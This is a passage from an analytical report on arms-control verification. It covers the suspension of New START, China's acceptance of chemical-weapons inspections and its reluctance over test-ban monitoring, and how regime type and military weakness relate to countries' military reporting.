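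They also notified each other whenever a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, published around 2020, reports 19,852 notifications. McFaul's *The Tragic End of the New START Treaty* puts the total at 23,369 by 3 March 2022, an average of nearly six a day since the treaty began. The notifications continued after the inspections had stopped.

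Nuclear transparency had narrowed before Russia refused any inspection, because New START was less intrusive than START I, the treaty it replaced. American monitors left the gates of the Votkinsk factory in December 2009, after two decades there. START I had also required each side to share the data that its missiles transmitted during most flight tests, while New START required this for no more than five tests a year.

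The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Expiration of New START* says Russia agreed to the treaty in 2010 because it did not restrict Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or stop Russia from replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that could carry several. On this view, Moscow accepted inspectors to get a treaty it liked. That is compatible with the weakness account, since favorable terms would not have been enough if inspections had endangered Russia's ability to retaliate.

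### From a pandemic pause to suspension

Both governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19, and they were still discussing how to restart them when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 8 August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not admit inspectors for the time being, saying that Western sanctions made it hard for Russian inspectors to get visas and fly to the United States. American officials denied this. In November Russia called off a meeting in Cairo that was meant to settle the dispute. In January 2023 the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty, the first such accusation according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

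Putin announced the suspension of Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian nuclear bomber base at Engels twice in December 2022. Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks and then asking to inspect the same bases. If he believed this, he had a strong reason to keep inspectors out, as Saddam Hussein did when he feared that UNSCOM was working with coup plotters.

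But Russia withheld much more than access to its bomber bases. From 28 February it also stopped sending the twice-yearly warhead totals and all the notifications the treaty required. A national total would not help anyone target a base with drones. Russia had continued to supply these totals after the invasion, declaring 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022 and 1,549 that September, one below the limit.

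Leverage better explains why Russia withheld the totals. According to Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks must involve Britain and France. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* also interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid. Russia itself cited the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy" and American work on missile defence in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026).

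The United States retaliated in stages, withholding its own data update in March 2023 and most of its notifications from 1 June. It kept sending notices of missile launches, which the two countries owe each other under a separate 1988 agreement (The Washington Times, 2023). Just after the suspension, Exchange Monitor had quoted an American official who expected these notices to continue. Both governments therefore kept sharing the information most likely to prevent an accidental war.

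It is hard to count the warheads inside a missile by satellite. In its report, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department called the inspections and data the United States had lost "uniquely valuable", while admitting that they would not have removed all the uncertainty.

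### Two treaties with no inspections to lose

Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In January 2019 the Russian military showed foreign officers a launch canister and some diagrams, but these could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

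Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, as it did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. He suggests that Russia may have felt that the 1987 treaty no longer gave it a fair military balance. A sense of military disadvantage may therefore have motivated Russia to cheat, while its closed political system may have made cheating less risky.

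Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023 is even weaker evidence about secrecy. The treaty has never come into force, so no state can demand an inspection under it. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. Putin said he wanted to mirror the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it.

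### Limits without inspectors since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but he did not offer inspections or data exchange. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally answered. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the two sides discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi as the treaty ran out. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as" the United States did.

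This restraint was formally one-sided and hard to check. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States had refused to observe the limits voluntarily and had chosen an arms race, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Later that month, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva conceded that Washington had not officially announced any increase in warheads, but said Washington was ready to load more onto existing missiles and to convert aircraft to carry them (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026).

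To meet New START's limits, the United States converted some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the conversions were permanent. Scappatura and Tanter report in *After New START* (2026) that Congress has ordered the Air Force to make 30 of the bombers nuclear-capable again. In this dispute, the United States was resisting Russian requests for more transparency.

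The data exchanges have not resumed. In October Ryabkov told RIA Novosti (2026) that there was no arms control dialogue with Washington apart from occasional meetings of senior officials on the sidelines of international events. The Shenzhen declaration included a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, but the next day he said he saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, 20 November 2026). On 5 December Lavrov said in Doha that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful. Kommersant reports that he wanted any new approach to take account of the British and French arsenals and of French plans for a European deterrent. These demands concern which weapons an agreement should cover and do not show what inspections Russia would accept if they were met.

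### What the order of events can show

Russia's signing of New START is the most useful evidence against a simple regime account. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had classed Russia as "not free" since 2004. Russia closed its army to treaty inspectors in 2007, then opened its missile bases to American inspectors in 2011. It had not become freer in between, but its military position was much better in long-range nuclear weapons than in conventional forces. The weakness account explains this difference in openness well.

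The weakness account explains the timing less well. The Russian army was probably at its weakest in the 1990s, when the government could barely pay its soldiers and lost a war in Chechnya, yet Russia accepted conventional inspections throughout the decade. It stopped them when oil money was paying for the army's recovery and Putin was tightening political control, which fits the regime account better. A defender of the weakness account can reply that NATO had also grown, so Russia's relative position may have worsened even as its army improved.

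Russia's withdrawal only partly followed the predicted order of conventional transparency first and nuclear last. When Russia left Open Skies in December 2021, nobody had inspected one of its missile bases for 21 months, but it was still supplying yearly figures on its conventional forces under the Vienna Document. The main evidence for the predicted order is Russia's suspension of the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, and disputes over Georgia, Moldova and missile defence also contributed to that decision.

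Neither regime type nor military weakness easily explains the events of 2022 and 2023. The war exposed Russian bases to attack and reduced Russia's conventional strength. It also led the government to close most of the remaining independent media and make it a crime to spread "false information" about the army. Either change could have made Moscow less willing to admit inspectors. But the nuclear balance had barely moved. In September 2022 the United States declared about 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia about 1,549, so nuclear weakness cannot explain Russia's suspension of New START. Russia also kept sending data for almost a year after the new censorship law, so repression at home did not immediately end the exchange. The conflict with Washington and Putin's wish for leverage explain the break better than regime type or military weakness does alone.

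Reciprocity explains several of the other withdrawals. NATO governments stopped sending data on conventional forces after Russia did, Russia left the Open Skies Treaty after the United States did, and Washington withheld its nuclear data after Moscow did. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule in authoritarian states could both block future treaties. The lower house of Russia's parliament voted 412 to 0 to revoke the country's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. The Trump administration ignored a law in which Congress required 120 days' notice before any announcement that the United States would leave Open Skies.

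## China under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties

Russia opened its missile bases to American inspectors after closing its army to them, and China has also accepted some inspections but not others. China has never let foreign inspectors count its warheads, yet by March 2025 it had received 710 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to its Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The Communist Party ruled throughout, so comparing the treaties shows which inspections one closed political system will accept.

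### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member, with no exemption for great powers. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 2 mostly covers their ingredients. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

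Each state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946, then reports every year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) describes the latest round, which covers past activities and what members expect to do at their plants in 2026.

In routine inspections, OPCW teams visit some of the declared plants. The operator of a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than a day. The team checks that the plant's work matches the declaration and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

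Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The host can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under rules called managed access, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit what inspectors test samples for, or restrict them to a few buildings that they choose at random. It must then try to show by other means that whatever it hid does not violate the treaty. Suppose a base has 50 identical bunkers and inspectors may enter ten. If five bunkers hold banned shells, the inspectors have a 69% chance of finding at least one, without seeing inside the other 40.

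No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. China has formally agreed to accept such inspections, but nobody knows how it would treat inspectors who arrived at a missile base.

### What inspectors have seen in China

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. It declared that it had once run small chemical weapons plants, and NTI, an American research group, describes their destruction as verified in its *China Chemical Overview*. According to CGTN's *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the government declared that it had destroyed all of them before ratifying, which would mean that China gave up no working plants by joining.

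By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. A government account in China Daily ranks China first among members in both inspections received and declared industrial facilities. The high total partly reflects the size of the industry. In 2008 China had 1,737 facilities open to inspection, about a third of the world's total. Inspectors have averaged about 18 industry visits a year, and at that pace would need some 95 years to visit all 1,737 once. The convention also caps visits to the less sensitive kinds of plant at 20 a year per country. China's record is good evidence that it admits inspectors, but much weaker evidence that they know its chemical industry well.

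At least one of the sites is military. *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, part of China's implementation report for 2016, covers Schedule 1 chemicals made in small quantities at the Chemical Defense Institute, a military research body. The convention allows such work for protection against chemical attack. China also reported its national programme for chemical defence that year. It was thus willing to tell an international body about work at a military laboratory, even though it had kept the headquarters of its missile force off the map.

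Trade gave China another reason to join. Since 2000 the convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it, which would have caused problems for what is now the world's largest chemical industry. China (2025) told the OPCW's executive council that it is now the organization's second-largest funder and pays over 20% of its budget.

### The shells Japan left behind

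China also benefits from the convention. Japanese forces made roughly 2,000 chemical attacks in China between 1937 and 1945, by some estimates, and abandoned many of their munitions when they retreated. The convention requires a state to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. Under a 1999 agreement, Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment for the work in China.

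The size of the task is uncertain. NTI estimates that there are 700,000 munitions, about 670,000 of them at Haerbaling in the north-east, whereas OPCW (2017) put the number buried there at 330,000. By May 2017 the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 46,000 items recovered elsewhere. The original deadline for completing the work was 2007, but it continues. In May 2026 shells ruptured during disposal and contaminated two Japanese workers, according to a news digest from the Indian defence institute IDSA (2026).

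China regularly uses OPCW meetings to press Japan over its abandoned chemical weapons. In November 2025 it complained that Japan's progress report focused on destruction and spending while avoiding the fundamental problems, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). Because China wants international inspectors to hold Japan to its promises, it has good reason to treat them well in its own factories.

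### American doubts

The United States has questioned China's compliance for most of the time the convention has been in force. NTI traces how the accusations changed. In its compliance report for 2001, the State Department concluded that China had an active programme of research on offensive chemical weapons and possibly a secret stockpile. In 2005 it no longer had enough information to say whether the research continued. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had fully declared its past activities, and it cited a spill of a blister agent at a pharmaceutical factory. A year later it judged China's account of its old programme accurate.

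A different concern arose in 2021. According to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and other Chinese organisations were doing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The department therefore "cannot certify" that China meets its obligations. This finding is milder than those against Russia, Iran, Syria and Burma, which the department certified as violators. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department raised the same concern the following year.

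American officials raised the matter with China in November 2023, and China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. But it had opposed a 2021 OPCW decision against spraying such drugs for that purpose, and it joined Iran, Russia and Syria in a statement that members may choose their own methods of policing.

Routine factory visits are unlikely to settle a dispute over small amounts of a drug in a military laboratory. A challenge inspection might, but American policy is normally to try diplomacy first, so the lack of an inspection does not mean that China has refused one.

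### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, a few months after China signed the convention, American intelligence concluded that a Chinese merchant ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher claimed to have "reliable information" and promised to inspect the ship. China called the United States a "self-appointed international policeman". President Jiang Zemin denied that the chemicals were aboard, and China offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai.

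The US Navy shadowed the ship for more than a month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). Saudi and Chinese officials then searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts advising. They found none of the chemicals, and the State Department admitted this in early September.

Hua Di, a Chinese missile specialist then at Stanford, later gave a different explanation. According to Stanford University News Service, he maintained that the chemicals had existed but that the Chinese had removed them from the Yinhe and assumed the Americans would know. If so, the intelligence was out of date rather than invented. This is only Hua's account, and the search neither supports nor contradicts it.

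The Yinhe affair made later American accusations easier to dismiss. A Los Angeles Times (1993) editorial noted that Washington had first raised the matter quietly and that China had publicised it, perhaps to help it reject future complaints about its exports. When American officials later traced sales of poison gas ingredients from China to Iran, the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* suggested that the memory of the Yinhe might make them reluctant to confront Beijing without conclusive proof.

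China had agreed to a search of the ship, and the search cleared it. But China objected that an accusation from a rival's intelligence service had been enough to force the search. That objection became a central issue in the test ban talks, where China's ambassador was Sha Zukang, who had represented it during the search at Dammam.

### Bargaining over the test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. China was still testing and did not want the talks to finish before 1996, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996.

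*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report sympathetic to Beijing, says China held firm on two issues late in the talks. China wanted every state capable of testing to join before the treaty took effect, and safeguards against abuse of on-site inspections.

Sha set out the second position in a June 1996 speech, which the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) summarises. He said that requests for inspection should rest mainly on readings from an international network of monitoring stations, because an international staff would check the instruments. He accepted that evidence from a state's own satellites and sensors could supplement these readings if it was technical, verifiable and lawfully obtained. But China was "categorically against" inspections prompted by reports from human sources, and it regarded any inspection as a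 last resort.

Sha did not mention the Yinhe, so its influence on this position is an inference. Sha did mention another reason for China to want these limits, which is that countries differ greatly in their ability to watch one another. If national intelligence could trigger inspections, the United States could accuse China far more often than China could accuse the United States. This is an argument from weakness in intelligence gathering rather than in the survival of missiles.

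The final test ban treaty gave China part of what it wanted. A government requesting an inspection may cite its own technical evidence as well as the monitoring network's, but a spy's report is not enough. The inspection also needs 30 votes in a 51-member council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. An evenly split council would therefore block a test ban inspection but not a chemical weapons inspection.

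China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. In 1999, after the US Senate rejected the treaty, Sha told China Daily that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", according to The Independent. China still has not ratified the treaty, which cannot take effect until China, the United States and seven other states do.

China's failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not necessarily mean that it resists inspections. China has announced 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent ban would preserve an American lead in test data. That gives China a military reason to hesitate over the ban itself, even if it has no objection to the inspections. China may also be waiting for the United States to ratify first.

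### Stations far from the test site

The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Its stations record tremors, low-frequency sound and airborne radioactive particles, and send the data to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. China is due to host 11 stations and a laboratory.

Progress on China's monitoring stations has been slow. They began sending data to Vienna only on 1 January 2014, more than 17 years after China signed the test ban treaty, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). The organisation certified the first station, which samples the air at Lanzhou, in December 2016, and four more the next year. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* now lists six stations as certified, four more as installed and one as under construction. It lists no agreement yet on the legal terms for running them. The state newspaper Global Times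 reported in *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) that the head of the CTBTO praised China in October 2025 for starting to certify two more.

The armed forces seem to have had a say in decisions about the monitoring stations. When the previous head of the CTBTO visited Beijing to discuss the stations, the hosts included a general from the department that develops the military's equipment, according to the CTBTO.

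None of the Chinese stations is in Xinjiang, the region that contains the Lop Nur test site. The nearest seismic station on the list, at Lanzhou, is more than 1,000 kilometres from Lop Nur. Negotiators fixed the locations in the treaty, so the lack of a station in Xinjiang is not a violation. But the stations China has opened are better placed to help monitor the rest of the world than to detect a very small explosion at Lop Nur.

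### The tremors of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a U.S. under secretary of state, accused China of having carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating the test ban treaty.

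The seismic evidence is thin. CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart. Their coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such faint signals are rough. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not tell what caused them. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (JIIA, 2026) records that eleven days earlier the CTBTO had said it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That statement is compatible with the later report, because an event too small to identify is not evidence of a test.

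Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude of 2.75 and argued that the signal looked like a single explosion, not mining. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR independently found that the wave pattern could fit an explosion, but it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Liang quotes NORSAR's caution that natural earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite photographs did not settle the question either.

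Decoupling makes it harder to rule out a test. Liang cites American scientists who thought that a cavity in rock like that at Lop Nur might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test could then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, and it could help China validate some weapon designs. But the same scientists thought that anyone trying this would face a serious problem, because they couldn't be sure how well the muffling would work.

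China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the energy secretary later ruled out nuclear explosions.

Yeaw also claimed that China had refused, during talks, to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. The Associated Press report of this claim, published in Newsday, includes China's general denial of testing but no Chinese account of the talks. If the claim is accurate, China refused instruments that could have helped to clear it. The refusal would still be poor evidence of a secret test, as Iraq's refusals were poor evidence of hidden weapons.

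The two governments quietly discussed the matter during 2026, along with the reported site visits that Beijing denies proposing. On 1 May, Britain, France and the United States suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss ways to detect tests of any size. The prospects worsened in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yeaw repeated the accusation at a public event at the United Nations and argued that the treaty's verification system was not good enough. Several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational". Washington made this complaint although neither it nor Beijing had ratified the treaty, which would allow inspections.

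### Civilian reactors

China has also accepted nuclear inspectors, but only at civilian facilities it offers for inspection. Under an agreement in force since 1989, it gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of these facilities, and the agency picks some to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its non-nuclear members, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, to place all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards, which check that none of it goes into weapons. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which in its case mainly adds reporting on nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear states.

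Safeguards of this kind reveal almost nothing about the Chinese arsenal, because the government leaves its weapons plants off the list. China's voluntary declarations of its civilian plutonium came closer. It began making them in the late 1990s, along with eight other countries, and stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016. At the time, it was preparing to build reactors and reprocessing plants that could, in principle, supply plutonium for weapons. China did not explain why it stopped, so the link is only a suspicion, but the timing is consistent with a government being less open about civilian material when it might matter to the nuclear force.

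### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Arrangement | Who must accept it | Who checks | What it could show about China's nuclear force | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemical inspections | All members | OPCW | Almost nothing | Accepts |
| Chemical challenge inspections | All members | OPCW | Possibly a good deal, with managed access | Accepts on paper; untested |
| Civilian nuclear safeguards | Voluntary for nuclear powers | International Atomic Energy Agency | Very little | Accepts at listed sites |
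| Test ban stations | States named in the treaty | CTBTO | Large tests | Hosts them, after long delays |
| Test ban inspections | All members, once in force | CTBTO | Activity at the test site | Signed but has not ratified |
| Seismic stations near Lop Nur | The United States claims to allow similar ones | Unclear | Very small tests | Refused, according to the United States |

Equal obligations matter less to China than its statements suggest. China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats all members alike, but it also accepted nuclear safeguards that favour China over most of the world. It reportedly refused monitoring stations near Lop Nur even though the United States claimed to be asking for no more than it allowed on its own territory.

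China clearly accepts inspection more easily when the inspector is international. In 1996 it objected to letting a rival's intelligence service decide where inspectors went. Yet it does not always insist on a neutral visitor or a civilian site, since it let American scientists into its nuclear laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s and accepted inspection at the Chemical Defense Institute. Limits on access are hard to judge because China has never faced a challenge inspection.

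China's record under binding arrangements best fits the view that it accepts transparency more readily the further the inspected activity is from its nuclear force. The old laboratory visits are an exception, but they were voluntary and China could end them at any time.

The weakness account easily explains why China accepted chemical inspections. China was far weaker than the United States in 1997, but a visit to a pesticide factory does not help anyone find a missile. Lop Nur is harder to explain, because a seismometer near the test site would not reveal which silos are loaded or where the mobile launchers are. The seismometer might reveal China's progress on new warheads, which matters to a country with much less test data than its rival, but this is a longer-term worry than a disarming strike.

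China, a one-party state, has received more chemical inspections than any democracy, which is evidence against explaining resistance to transparency by regime type alone. Some democracies have been less willing to accept the treaties or their inspections. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had not ratified it by the end of 2023, and India has never signed the test ban treaty. The United States joined the convention, but its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

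Coe and Vaynman's version of the regime account fits China's behavior better, because it concerns what else an inspector might see. Many Chinese chemical plants sell abroad, so foreigners already know something about them. Lop Nur is a closed military area in a heavily policed region, and even a few foreign technicians there might notice things unrelated to testing. Unattended instruments would reduce that risk. If an international body offered to run such instruments at Lop Nur and in Nevada on the same terms, neither the safety of China's missiles nor its old complaint about rival intelligence services would be a good reason for China to refuse.

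## Regime type and military reporting across countries

China has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections under a closed political system, but one country's record cannot show how closed systems usually behave. Many governments are asked for military data every year under several international schemes. Democracies generally disclose more than dictatorships. It is harder to tell whether democracy is the reason, because the records do not identify the rival each government fears.

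### Four measures of openness

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, mainly covers the arms trade. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, asks governments each year for their imports and exports of small arms and of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting weapons already in service or bought from domestic factories is optional. Countries without an arms industry, which are often the weaker ones, therefore have more to disclose. A government that buys its tanks abroad has to report each purchase, while one that builds its own can leave them out of a complete report. But an importer that doesn't report may hide little, because the exporter often reports the same deal. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the global arms trade by volume, since the biggest exporters report fairly consistently.

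The UN Report on Military Expenditures grew out of proposals to cut military budgets. The cuts never happened, and according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, the aim gradually shifted to building confidence between states. Governments can choose how much to disclose. The longest form divides spending by service and purpose, with separate lines for items such as ships and nuclear warheads. The shortest gives a single total, and a country with no military spending can send a "nil" report.

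European governments exchange the Vienna Document's yearly figures through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states. A separate exchange covers arms transfers. *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Control* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020) examines it alongside the Register. Participation in OSCE reporting fell in 2019, according to SIPRI, and a similar scheme in South America apparently ended. The European exchanges are closer than the UN schemes to the kind of transparency in dispute, because each government knows exactly which potential enemies will receive its figures.

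The Government Defence Integrity Index, from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, grades countries from A to F on how well their defence institutions guard against corruption. Many of its questions concern openness to parliament, auditors and citizens. Transparency International's *Unlocking Access* criticises governments for often using blanket national security exemptions to withhold such information. A strong parliament improves a country's grade, so democracies tend to score well almost by definition. The index is therefore a poor test of whether democracy causes openness, and it measures domestic openness more than openness towards rivals.

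### Who sends in the forms

Both UN schemes are voluntary, and participation has varied a great deal.

| Year | Spending reports | Register reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 67 | More than 100 |
| 2017 | 41 | 45 |
| 2023 | 64 | 74 |
| 2024 | 57 | 65 |

The spending column counts the reports the United Nations had received when it published each annual summary, so it leaves out late ones. The Register figures come from SIPRI and UNODA. Only 36 governments had reported their spending in time for the 2015 summary. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists 62, just under a third of UN members.

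Office routine is a likelier cause of these swings than weakness or regime type. The number of democracies did not nearly double between 2015 and 2023, nor did dozens of countries suddenly become safe from their rivals. In 2025 the UN sent governments a request in February and reminders in March and April, then held a training workshop with SIPRI. The workshop used a SIPRI guide to filling in the form from budgets a government has already published, so an official who needs the guide probably isn't protecting a secret.

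A legal duty to report seems to help. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, must report their arms exports and imports every year. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, shows that 68% of the 113 governments that owed a report for 2024 had submitted one almost ten months after the deadline. But governments that join such a treaty were probably more willing to report in the first place.

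Members can also make their reports private, which means other members can see them but the public cannot. Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) found that the private share of annual reports rose from 7% for 2015 to 34% for 2020. New members also report on their arms trade controls, and 23 governments made these reports private, although at least 83% of them had reported publicly on the same controls under another UN programme. That looks more like caution or poor coordination between offices than an attempt to hide something from an enemy.

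### Absent democracies and present dictatorships

The 2025 spending list fits poorly with a simple version of either account. Belarus and Kazakhstan, both authoritarian, sent the longest form. Britain, the United States, India, Canada, China and Russia were missing. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France and Israel had reported, and Israel gave a single total. Some of the missing governments may have reported late, in which case the UN would have put their figures online separately. But the United Nations catalogue lists Britain, Russia and the United States among the governments in the 2001 edition, and Britain and the United States were as clearly democracies in 2025 as Russia was an autocracy.

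The countries around Russia give the regime account better support. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania are all far weaker than Russia, yet they reported their spending and Russia did not. However, they had NATO's protection, and a budget figure does not reveal where weapons are. Armenia has no comparable protection. It lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020 and is the weaker and freer of the two countries. Armenia sent the UN a single spending total, while Azerbaijan was missing from the list of reporting states.

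Some reporting lapses have little to do with regime type or military weakness. China stopped reporting to the Register in the late 1990s because the United States had included its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. Neither decision coincided with a corresponding change in how open China's political system was. In 2020, China also joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States has never ratified.

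In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements that he judged contrary to American interests, including the UN Register of Conventional Arms (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The United States is a democracy, the strongest military power and the world's largest arms exporter, yet it decided to stop taking part in a scheme that revealed little about its own forces. American law still requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales, and most of these notices are public, which limits how much the withdrawal hides.

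### What democracy predicts

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland first tested the link between democracy and disclosure using economic data. In *Democracy and Transparency* they found that democracies make more policy-relevant data available. The result held after they controlled for income per person, participation in International Monetary Fund programmes, changes over time and fixed differences between countries. Controlling for fixed differences means comparing a country under democracy with the same country under dictatorship, so geography and long-standing administrative habits cannot explain the result unless the habits changed along with the regime.

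Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014) later turned this idea into an index in *Measuring Transparency*, covering 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. The index scores governments on which figures they supply from the World Bank's list of economic and social indicators. Its statistical model gives more weight to figures that separate open governments from closed ones than to figures that nearly every government supplies. Hollyer, Ge and colleagues (2024) updated the index using 228 indicators, but this was not a direct replication because the World Bank's reporting policies had changed.

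If dictatorships also withhold civilian data such as school enrolment figures, fear of attack is unlikely to be the reason, because these figures are of little use to an enemy. They may lack the staff to collect the data, or they may fear that citizens who learn how badly the government is performing will find it easier to organise against it. Such withholding is good evidence that closed political systems themselves cause some secrecy. But it does not show how much of their *military* secrecy has the same cause, since a dictator who hides economic failure from the public could still be hiding missiles because he fears an enemy.

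The most direct comparison of regime types on military data is SIPRI's survey of budgets for 2021, which counted how many countries published a breakdown of military spending into at least three categories. Of the 175 countries with armed forces, 99 did. These included every high-performing democracy, 52% of hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, and 19% of authoritarian states. SIPRI did not control for threat or relative strength.

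Differences in military strength can produce a gap in transparency between democracies and autocracies even if regime type has no effect. Suppose 80 of 100 democracies are stronger than their main rival, but only 20 of 100 autocracies are. If 80% of strong states and 30% of weak ones publish a breakdown, whatever their political system, then 70% of the democracies and 40% of the autocracies will publish one.

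But strength alone could hardly produce a gap as large as SIPRI's. If publication depended only on strength, the gap in publication could not exceed the gap in the share of strong states. To get from 19% to 100%, strong states would have to be at least 81 percentage points more common among high-performing democracies than among autocracies. That is implausible, because many small democracies have larger neighbours. Regime type, or something that goes with it such as wealth, probably explains much of the difference in budget publication.

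Reporting also varied by region. Every country in North America and Western Europe published a breakdown, and none in Central Asia did. The rate was 20% in the Middle East, where many governments are authoritarian and many face military rivals, so the two explanations are hard to separate there. East Asia had a rate of 33%, as did Central America and the Caribbean. Few Central American or Caribbean governments face a serious military threat, and many hold competitive elections, so both explanations would predict a higher rate there. Local custom or a shortage of staff may matter more.

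Threat may also change the effect of regime type. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021) found that democracies devote considerably less to their armed forces than non-democracies do, but only where neither faces a significant external threat. If disclosure followed the same pattern, democracies would be more open than non-democracies when they felt safe, but about as secretive when they felt threatened. Britain's behaviour in 1932 would fit this pattern, but the study measured spending, not disclosure.

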